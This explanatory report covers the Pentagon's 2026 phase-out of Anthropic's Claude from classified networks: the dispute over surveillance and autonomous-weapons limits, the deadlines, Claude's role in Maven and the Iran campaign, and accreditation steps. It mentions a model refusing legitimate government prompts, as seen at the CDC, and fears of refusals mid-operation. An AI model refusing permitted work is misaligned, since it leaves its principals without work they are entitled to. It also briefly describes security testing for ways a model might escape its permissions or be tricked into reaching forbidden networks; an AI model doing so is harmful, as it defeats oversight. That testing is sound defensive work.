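# Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's Classified Work, 2026

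## What was ordered, and when did the six months begin?

Claude is an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Until early 2026 it was the main commercial model on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the department six months to phase them out. The order ended a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the department would not accept any limit beyond the law. Over the following months the department signed agreements with rival suppliers, tested their models and moved its classified work onto them. In October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

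*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of how this began. The court ruled mostly for Anthropic, which had brought this lawsuit and one other, but the order's chronology rests largely on facts that neither side disputed.

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns in language from an enormous quantity of text and uses them to answer questions, summarize documents or write code. If someone connects it to other software, it can also carry out tasks with little supervision. A classified network is a government computer network with no connection to the public internet, on which officials may handle secret or top secret information. The department currently goes by two names. Its name in a 1949 statute is the Department of Defense, but an executive order of September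 2025 introduced "Department of War", which appears in most of the official papers on this affair. "Pentagon", the name of its headquarters, refers to the department under either name.

Anthropic was founded in 2021 and is based in San Francisco (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). Dario Amodei is its co-founder and chief executive. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made the decisions for the government. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei for weeks before the break, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

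US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of Claude that Anthropic made for national security users. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. When the relationship broke down, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

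### The dispute over two limits

Neither limit was new in 2026. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, although by January 2026 it allowed many uses that the ordinary commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon's position, however, had changed. In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI chat models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this a general policy, instructing officials to write an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance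 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These restrictions existed only in the contract. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with the model. The dispute was therefore over what the Pentagon would promise and whether a supplier could ask for such a promise.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a capable model could combine them into a full picture of each person's life across the whole population. Amodei supported using AI for lawful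 foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

Amodei's argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. By fully autonomous weapons he meant ones that choose and attack their targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run them and that the guardrails they would need do not exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

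The Pentagon first replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, CBS News reported. This does not answer the surveillance argument very well. If Amodei is right that the government may lawfully buy those records, an "any lawful use" term would let it use Claude to sift through them. The reply also does not settle the point about weapons, because a use can be legal even if the model cannot do it reliably.

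A better argument for the Pentagon is that the military answers to elected officials and to the law, so a private company should not be able to add further rules about how it fights. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had indicated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is how the exception would have worked, it is easy to see why a military customer would refuse it. The government also feared that more limits would follow the first two. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told appeals judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic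 blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic denied wanting any such role. Amodei said in his statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Michael cited one remark to a software vendor in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the government did not dispute this. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy.

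The dispute was heated partly because the Pentagon depended on a single supplier. A company's limits restrict the Pentagon much more when that company is the only one on the classified networks than when it is one of several. Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

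At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential. On 26 February he publicly refused the terms and offered to help with a smooth transition to another provider if the Pentagon dropped the company.

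### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on his social media platform, Truth Social, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave "Agencies like the Department of War" a six-month phase-out period. He also warned Anthropic to be helpful during that period or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

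A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Officials later narrowed the ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defense contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Hegseth also wrote that Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon during the handover "for a period of no more than six months".

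Trump gave agencies six months to stop using the product, while Hegseth set six months as the maximum time Anthropic would keep supplying it, which implied that the Pentagon could finish sooner. Both periods started that day. Anthropic apparently learned of the decisions when they were made public. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued the same day, the company said it had received no direct word from the Pentagon or the White House on where the talks stood.

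Michael then set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed a formal supply chain risk designation on 3 March. This finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on national security grounds. Hegseth used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. Talks had not quite stopped. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

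Accounts of the designation give three different dates. The documents are dated 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had informed the company, as Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press, so some news stories count from that day.

In the memorandum that followed, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks, with exemptions possible in rare cases. Sources disagree on this date too. The Northern District of California dates the memorandum 5 March. CBS News, which obtained a copy, gives 6 March and adds that senior leaders received it the following Monday, 9 March. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), from Reuters, which also saw the document, gives 6 March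 as well. That date is likelier, since two news organizations that saw the memorandum agree on it, and it makes the deadline one day later than the court's date would.

### Counting the days

Six months from 27 February is 27 August. The memorandum's 180 days end on 1 September if counted from 5 March, or on 2 September if counted from 6 March.

Most accounts leave out a later deadline. Breaking Defense obtained a second memorandum from Davies, stamped 2 April, that again allowed 180 days, counted from that date. This moved the deadline to 29 September, and an official website where contractors report their compliance gives the same date. The two memoranda match almost word for word. The main difference is that the April version no longer describes Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

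Breaking Defense does not explain the second memorandum, but it may have been a response to a court ruling. On 26 March the district court in California had temporarily blocked the February orders and one of the two designations, but had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. A removal order that did not mention the designation would be easier to defend under that ruling. This is an inference from the dates and the wording, and no official has confirmed it.

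| Starting point | Period | End |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by Trump and Hegseth, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| First removal memorandum, 5 March (court's date) | 180 days | 1 September |
| First removal memorandum, 6 March (press copies) | 180 days | 2 September |
| Second removal memorandum, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

None of these periods starts in May, although some coverage from that month gave the impression that a new six months had just begun. Counted from May, the period would have run into November. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with several other companies for AI on classified networks. Around 21 May, Bloomberg's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* described how 25 experienced military users were comparing candidate models, and mentioned the six-month wind-down alongside the new agreements and the tests.

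Bloomberg's text rules this out. It places the six months "following the split with Anthropic", which happened in February. It also says the tests began three days after Hegseth's declaration, so they began on 2 March, the day before he signed the designation. The testing became public only in May.

Earlier reports agree. On 27 February, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had six months, and Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) described Hegseth's handover period the same night. By 11 March, Reuters was calling the six-month phase-out "previously announced". Work on replacements was also well under way before the May agreements. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital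 and AI officer, as saying that the department was already pursuing several other models. He expected it to take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations against Iran.

Whether the Pentagon switched on time depends on when the six months began. If they began in May, its October announcement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products would count as early. But the six months that Trump and Hegseth actually set ended on 27 August. That day, the California court ruled that the February orders and the designation it was reviewing were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, left the other designation in place.

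By then the Pentagon was working to the later date. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, to leave almost a month for paperwork before the 29 September deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the classified systems were on track to finish "by the end of the month", Vincent reported.

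## What classified work relied on Claude?

Military users generally reached Claude through other companies' software. The most important example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and other data and to plan operations. The data-analysis company Palantir makes Maven, and Claude was one component of it. News reports from early 2026 often don't distinguish Claude from Maven, which makes it hard to tell what work relied on Claude.

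### How Claude came in

Anthropic's first national security deployments had begun by mid-2024. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Their press release, published in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), covered the then-current Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which would run inside Palantir's AI Platform, a product that connects language models to an organization's own data. The companies expected officials to use Claude to process large amounts of complex data, review and prepare documents, and make better-informed decisions when time was short.

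According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), Claude would be available on a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for cloud services that hold secret data. This let Anthropic onto secret networks without building its own system. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon began to integrate Claude into Maven at about the same time.

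Claude Gov followed in March 2025, again through partner platforms. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), saying that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. Anthropic had trained them to refuse fewer requests involving classified material, interpret intelligence and defense documents better, and handle languages and cybersecurity data important to these agencies.

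Refusals are a practical problem for a government customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The commercial product has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the monitor cannot change how the model behaves and that Anthropic cannot see the scores.

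Claude was on classified networks before Anthropic's best-known Pentagon contract, the prototype agreement of July 2025 with the department's chief digital and AI office. When Anthropic announced that agreement, it said Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. Under the agreement, Anthropic would look for the military tasks where its models could help most, build prototypes fine-tuned (further trained) on the department's data, and study how adversaries might use AI. Claude's use in Maven seems to have been covered by a different contract. In his memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael referred to terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", meaning a company that contracts directly with the Pentagon.

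### What the model does inside Maven

Maven predates Claude, and much of what it does doesn't involve language. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Palantir later expanded it into a system that merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this. Maven also identifies which friendly unit is best placed to hit a target and proposes an attack route and munitions.

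A language model adds the ability to work with text on request. Claude cannot do this from its training alone, because a deployed model does not change: to update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. It therefore contains nothing about this morning's radar contacts or last night's intercepted messages. Other software has to supply that material each time, usually in a sequence like this:

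1. A user makes a request in ordinary language. An analyst might ask for everything reported in the past two days about mobile missile launchers near a certain port, with the most urgent items first.
2. Maven's software searches the available databases and retrieves the documents and sensor reports that match. A sensor report may by now be a line of text giving a time, a location and the label that an image-recognition program attached to an object.
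3. The software combines this material with the request and some standing instructions into one long prompt. Claude produces a summary, an answer or a ranked list from it.
4. A person reads the result, checks it against the originals if there is time, and decides what to do. If the matter leads to a strike, Maven's planning tools and the officers who approve targets take over.

This is the common way to connect a language model to a private database. The port and the launchers are invented. Public descriptions of Maven are less detailed than the list but consistent with it. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people who said that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. A workflow here is a fixed chain of such steps, so the software probably used the model at several points.

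Errors can come from the source data or from the model. If a database entry is ten years out of date, an accurate summary of it will be too. The model can leave out something important or state something its sources do not support. A user who sees only the final list may have trouble telling which has happened.

Accounts differ on how large a role Claude played. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a narrow one, in which Claude quickly scans and summarizes relevant documents and Maven takes in the results along with much other data. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* similarly concludes that Claude summarizes information but "can't pull a trigger". The Washington Post's sources described a much larger role. Two of them said that while the military was planning for Iran, Maven, "powered by Claude",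 suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare also describes a combined system that can generate lists of sites such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic value.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the larger claims describe Maven and Claude together. Precise coordinates would have to come from sensor data or an existing database, even if Claude then used them. Albergotti's description is the safer guide to what Claude did by itself, but "summarizes" may understate its role. Someone who has to get through hundreds of possible targets will look first at the top of the list, so a model that helps order the list has some influence over what the military strikes, even though it doesn't make the decisions.

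### Intelligence analysis, the Maduro raid and Iran

Intelligence analysis is the best-documented use. Anthropic and Palantir both advertised it, the usage policy for Pentagon work expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and neither side in the lawsuit disputed that defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude. Public sources give few details about particular cases. The Washington Post mentions that officials also used Claude to counter terrorist plots, but does not describe them.

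The evidence is thinner for the operation in early January 2026 in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, said on the record in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* (2026) that an image had circulated afterwards showing Claude operating alongside Maven during the raid. He said the image led Anthropic officials to question Palantir. Shanahan had already left the military, so his account was based on the image rather than on seeing Claude in use.

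Court papers offer some indirect support. The government complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, which would make little sense if nobody had used it there. The court's order does not name the operation, but the description matches the Maduro raid. Claude's contribution is unknown, and could have been anything from summarizing background documents in the weeks before the raid to processing reports during it.

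The Pentagon claims that an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the raid afterwards, and Anthropic denies it, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The Northern District of California could not tell from the government's record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the task, questioned the morality or legality of the operation, or meant something else.

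Evidence for the use of Claude against Iran is much stronger. The US and Israel attacked on 28 February, one day into the phase-out, when the Pentagon could still use Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Two of the three sources for the Washington Post's account of Maven in the campaign said that this was Claude's first use in a major war.

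These people were anonymous, but others spoke publicly. On 12 March, torre.news' *Palantir is still using Anthropic's Claude as Pentagon blacklist plays out* (2026) reported that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, had confirmed that his company was still using Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* also reported that Claude was in the Maven platform that the military had deployed for the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" sift large amounts of data in seconds, but he did not name the tools.

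The best-known numbers from the campaign are little evidence of how much it relied on Claude. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days. Many of these would have been on target lists for years. It would also be hard to identify afterwards the strikes in which AI mattered. A US military spokesperson said in March that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the military cannot tell whether a strike involved AI, it is unlikely to know whether the strike involved Claude.

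### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that UN and Iranian officials put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12. O'Connor later put the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

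The building was a target at least a decade after the wall had separated it from the base, and Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people for this. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the US had compiled over decades and Central Command maintained. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer vision check, in which software compares older and newer images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

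Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, Klare notes. Another early report, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, concluded that a chatbot like Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target.

Later reports put more of the blame on Maven. In September Bloomberg published an investigation of the strike. According to a Russian summary, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), it found that the Pentagon had relied on outdated data, satellite images and the Maven system. By November, according to O'Connor, several news organizations had cited US officials who described outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Klare mentions a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human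 supervision. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own investigation.

The early and late accounts can both be largely right. An old database entry could have been the original mistake, and a fast system with too few people checking it could have let the mistake through. O'Connor reports that former officials take a similar view of the war's AI-supported systems generally, saying that they largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Neither account implies that Claude played a part. "AI" in these reports mostly means Maven, and a target could pass from an old list into a strike plan without any language model processing it.

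Amodei said in a Bloomberg interview in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that he called it "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. His ignorance is plausible, because the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not view the military's prompts. Before that finding, in February, people familiar with the matter had disagreed about how much of the Pentagon's use of Claude the company could see, according to Axios.

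His point about human decisions is correct as a reading of the policy, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, but it is less reassuring about safety. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies the use of AI in war, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence behind a target. A person with very little time and an out-of-date file can approve a school as a target without violating Anthropic's limits.

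### Dependence on one model

Claude was the only commercial language model on the classified networks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available to the military in February 2026 only on unclassified systems, Axios reported. The classified networks also had other kinds of AI, such as the image recognition that Maven had used for years.

Anthropic entered classified work first partly through its business partners. Amazon, one of its main investors, already ran cloud services for classified work, and Palantir already had software in military use. Security approval is slow, which helped whichever company started early. Michael also attributed Anthropic's lead to rival AI companies being less aggressive in pursuing large organizations as customers and in sending engineers to work with them (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Some rivals also had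 contracts to settle. OpenAI told Axios that classified work would require a new or modified agreement.

Michael dates the Pentagon's alarm to the weeks after the Maduro raid. He said on a podcast in March that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether its AI had been used in the raid. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down, or if the model refused a request in the middle of the next operation. He raised this with Hegseth, and said it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders to realize they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

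This is one side's account, which Michael gave a few days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) had already traced the conflict to early January and to the Palantir partnership, so at least the timing has a source other than Michael.

Some of the risks he worried about were more realistic than others. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, so the company could not have switched Claude off during a raid. Claude could still have refused a request, because a model's tendency to refuse comes from its training and remains after deployment. The CDC episode was a real example, though it involved the commercial version. Pirate Wires' *How the military is using Palantir*, which draws on an interview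 with Michael, attributes the episode to an update that crippled the agency's AI systems, and reports that it added to the administration's fears about who controls the technology. The court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

The most serious risk was that the Pentagon would have no other language model ready on its classified networks if Anthropic stopped supplying new models or the two sides could not agree on a contract. Michael told reporters in September, according to Vincent, that the Pentagon would also have been in trouble if its only model had fallen behind the competition. That is a strong argument for having several suppliers.

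The depth of the dependence is less certain. Shanahan called Claude the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military" and thought it made no sense to remove it from all the systems it supported just as service members were becoming skilled with it. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. One of The Washington Post's sources said that if Amodei ordered the military to stop using Claude, the government would use its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

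Some of the evidence for dependence on Claude, however, is about Maven as a whole. The Washington Post cites a Georgetown University study in which Maven let an artillery unit do the work of 2,000 staff with a team of 20. Commanders had also used earlier versions of Maven, before Claude was part of it, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 and to support Israel after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Without a language model, then, Maven would still have had its maps, data feeds and planning tools, but would have lost the summaries, the plain-language requests and whatever workflows Palantir had built around them. Michael said in September that Maven's move away from Claude had finished months earlier.

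No public source gives the number of people who used Claude for classified work. The closest figure is The Washington Post's count of more than 20,000 military personnel on Maven as of May 2025, but some of them may never have used its Claude features, and intelligence agencies also had users. The number of systems is also unknown. Defense contractors sold the government products that included Claude or were built with it, but the court's order says only that they did so "to various degrees". The ceiling of the July 2025 agreement is public, but not how much the Pentagon spent under it or what Palantir paid Anthropic for the model inside Maven. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that federal disclosures of AI use showed Claude at five or more agencies, but that figure includes agencies that were only testing it.

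## What must a model pass before it runs on a classified network?

Before an AI model can run on a classified network, officials must separately approve the company that will handle classified material, the cloud service that will run the model, the finished system that contains it, and the connection between that system and the network. Most of these approvals are not about the model itself. Anthropic tells its government customers that the Pentagon's impact levels are certifications for cloud services, and that AI models are "software components" that run inside those services.

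Some of these approvals take far longer than the six months that Trump and Hegseth allowed for replacing Claude. Anthropic's company clearance took 18 months. Google worked for nearly three years to get approval to host secret data, according to Washington Technology's *Google is ‘all in’ on government business* (2025). A replacement could arrive on time only if its maker, or a partner, already held most of the approvals.

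The main rulebook for commercial clouds is DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA is the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's shared networks. Its guide requires two decisions. DISA first judges whether a cloud service is secure enough to hold military data. The part of the military that wants to use the service then accepts the remaining risk for its own system. Other approvals come before, between and after these two, and a new supplier would usually meet them in this order:

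| Approval | Who decides | What they examine | What later projects can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | The company's ownership, managers and premises | The clearance itself, for other classified contracts |
| Provisional authorization of the cloud | DISA | The cloud's safeguards, at a given impact level | The cloud's safeguards, for any system built on it |
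| Security testing of the model | DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), for GenAI.mil | Ways for an attacker to get in, or for the model to get out | Tests of the surrounding software, but few tests of the model |
| Authorization to operate | An official of the organization that uses the system | The whole system, with its data, users and settings | Sometimes the whole decision, if it covers the entire Pentagon |
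| Connection approval | DISA and the Pentagon's chief information officer | The link between the cloud and the military network | Existing approved links |

### Clearing the company

A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information. The clearance covers the company as well as its buildings. DCSA looks at who owns and controls the business, including any foreign influence. Senior managers need personal clearances, as do staff who will work with the classified system.

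A company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own, because it needs a sponsor and a reason to see classified material. According to DISA's guide, a new cloud provider cannot get approval to host secret data until it has a contract, because the contract produces the form that allows DCSA to clear the provider's buildings. A provider that already has cleared buildings from another contract avoids this problem, which gives established military suppliers a large head start.

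The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed the company to support classified projects, but it was not an approval of Claude and did not provide a classified computer to run Claude on.

### Approving the cloud

The impact levels grade a cloud service by the sensitivity of the data it may hold. DISA no longer uses levels 1 and 3.

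- Level 2 is for public information and other unclassified data that needs little protection.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which a law or government policy requires officials to safeguard.
- Level 5 is for controlled information that needs stronger protection, and for unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for classified information up to secret.

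The Pentagon builds its assessment on FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets common security standards for cloud services so that each federal agency does not have to repeat the same checks. An accredited outside assessor tests the service against a list of safeguards, called controls. For levels 5 and 6, the controls are those of FedRAMP High, the program's strictest set, plus the Pentagon's own additions. Some part of the Pentagon has to sponsor the service. DISA's staff then review the assessor's report, and a DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. At level 6, DCSA helps to validate the report.

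The guide, issued in January 2025, includes some measures to save time. The same assessor can test the FedRAMP and Pentagon requirements together. DISA reuses the evidence from earlier FedRAMP reviews, and a service that passes at one level is automatically authorized at the levels below it. Authorization doesn't extend to higher levels, so a company with a level 5 authorization can use its paperwork toward level 6 but can't host secret data on the strength of level 5 alone.

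Anthropic's best-known approvals were of the lower kind. The California court dates Claude's authorization for FedRAMP High and levels 4 and 5 to June 2025, although Amazon had announced it on 23 May in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). Bedrock is Amazon's service for running AI models made by various companies. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), published on 11 June, the approval covered two versions of Claude on Bedrock, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic said newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, might follow.

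Neither version could reach a secret network from a level 5 data center. Even a very secure one is in the wrong place and lacks the required connections. A level 6 cloud must run on equipment separate from the provider's other infrastructure, in cleared buildings with cleared staff, and users reach it through private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network.

Anthropic's *Claude for government* also separates unclassified from classified approvals. Its table lists one set of Claude models on Bedrock as approved for FedRAMP High and level 5 but not for classified work, and the "Gov models" on Bedrock as approved for classified work but not for FedRAMP High or level 5. The unclassified approvals were not a step toward classified work, since Palantir was offering Claude on a level 6 system in November 2024, about seven months before the unclassified authorization of June 2025.

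Claude could get onto classified networks so early because of a rule that DISA calls inheritance. A software product that runs on a cloud with a level 6 authorization inherits the cloud's safeguards, such as guarded buildings and protected servers, so the assessor can concentrate on what the software company has added. AWS advertises its authorization to military customers as a "reusable certification" that shortens their own approvals. An AI company that supplies a model to such a product can benefit from the work of both the cloud provider and the software company.

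Even with inheritance, DISA still has to assess the software product itself, and the product may lose its authorization if the underlying cloud loses its own. Anthropic also relies on a partner's authorization for unclassified work. Claude for Government runs inside an environment for which Palantir holds the FedRAMP High authorization.

### What "impact level 7" means

The War Department's 1 May 2026 release on its new AI agreements said the companies would deploy their products at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)". DISA's guide has no level 7. It covers information only up to secret and says other policies govern anything higher. An earlier edition had a section on clouds "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

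Journalists had to guess what level 7 covers. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as supporting "highly restricted data", while Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) says that the level above 6 "is not specified". Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) describes both levels as approved for information up to secret. That is very unlikely to be right, because level 6 already covers everything up to secret, so a separate level would have no purpose.

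"Level 7" most likely means top secret, perhaps together with programs that restrict access further. Approval for top secret work follows different rules. Microsoft states that its secret cloud has a level 6 authorization from DISA, and that its top secret cloud has one under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' own policy. Anyone checking whether a model has "level 7" approval should therefore look for an authorization under that directive.

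### Testing the model and authorizing the system

A model on an approved cloud can still be easy to attack or able to reach things it should not. Most public information about how the Pentagon tests for this comes from GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified data. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official who took part in such tests calls the process "arduous". The team has to find enough computing power, track users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. DISA builds this environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers could break into it or the model could escape from it.

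A model escaping is ordinarily a permissions problem. A model that can run programs or call other software might use them to reach a database or network that its users are not allowed to access. The testers want to find such a route before the model, or someone who has tricked it, does.

These steps took months even for unclassified work. OpenAI and the Pentagon began preparing a version of ChatGPT for the portal in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it launched on 31 August. The equivalent tests for classified networks are not public. They may be stricter, but a team that can reuse an existing cloud for secret data would have less to build.

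Security testing also does not show whether a model gives good answers, so military users have to compare candidates on their own tasks.

The system next needs an authorization to operate, for which a designated official in the organization that will use it reviews the evidence and accepts the remaining risk in writing. For a system like Maven, this official would want to know which databases the model can read, who can log in, and whether the model can do anything besides produce text. The cloud's authorization doesn't cover these questions, though it covers many lower-level ones, such as how the provider protects its servers.

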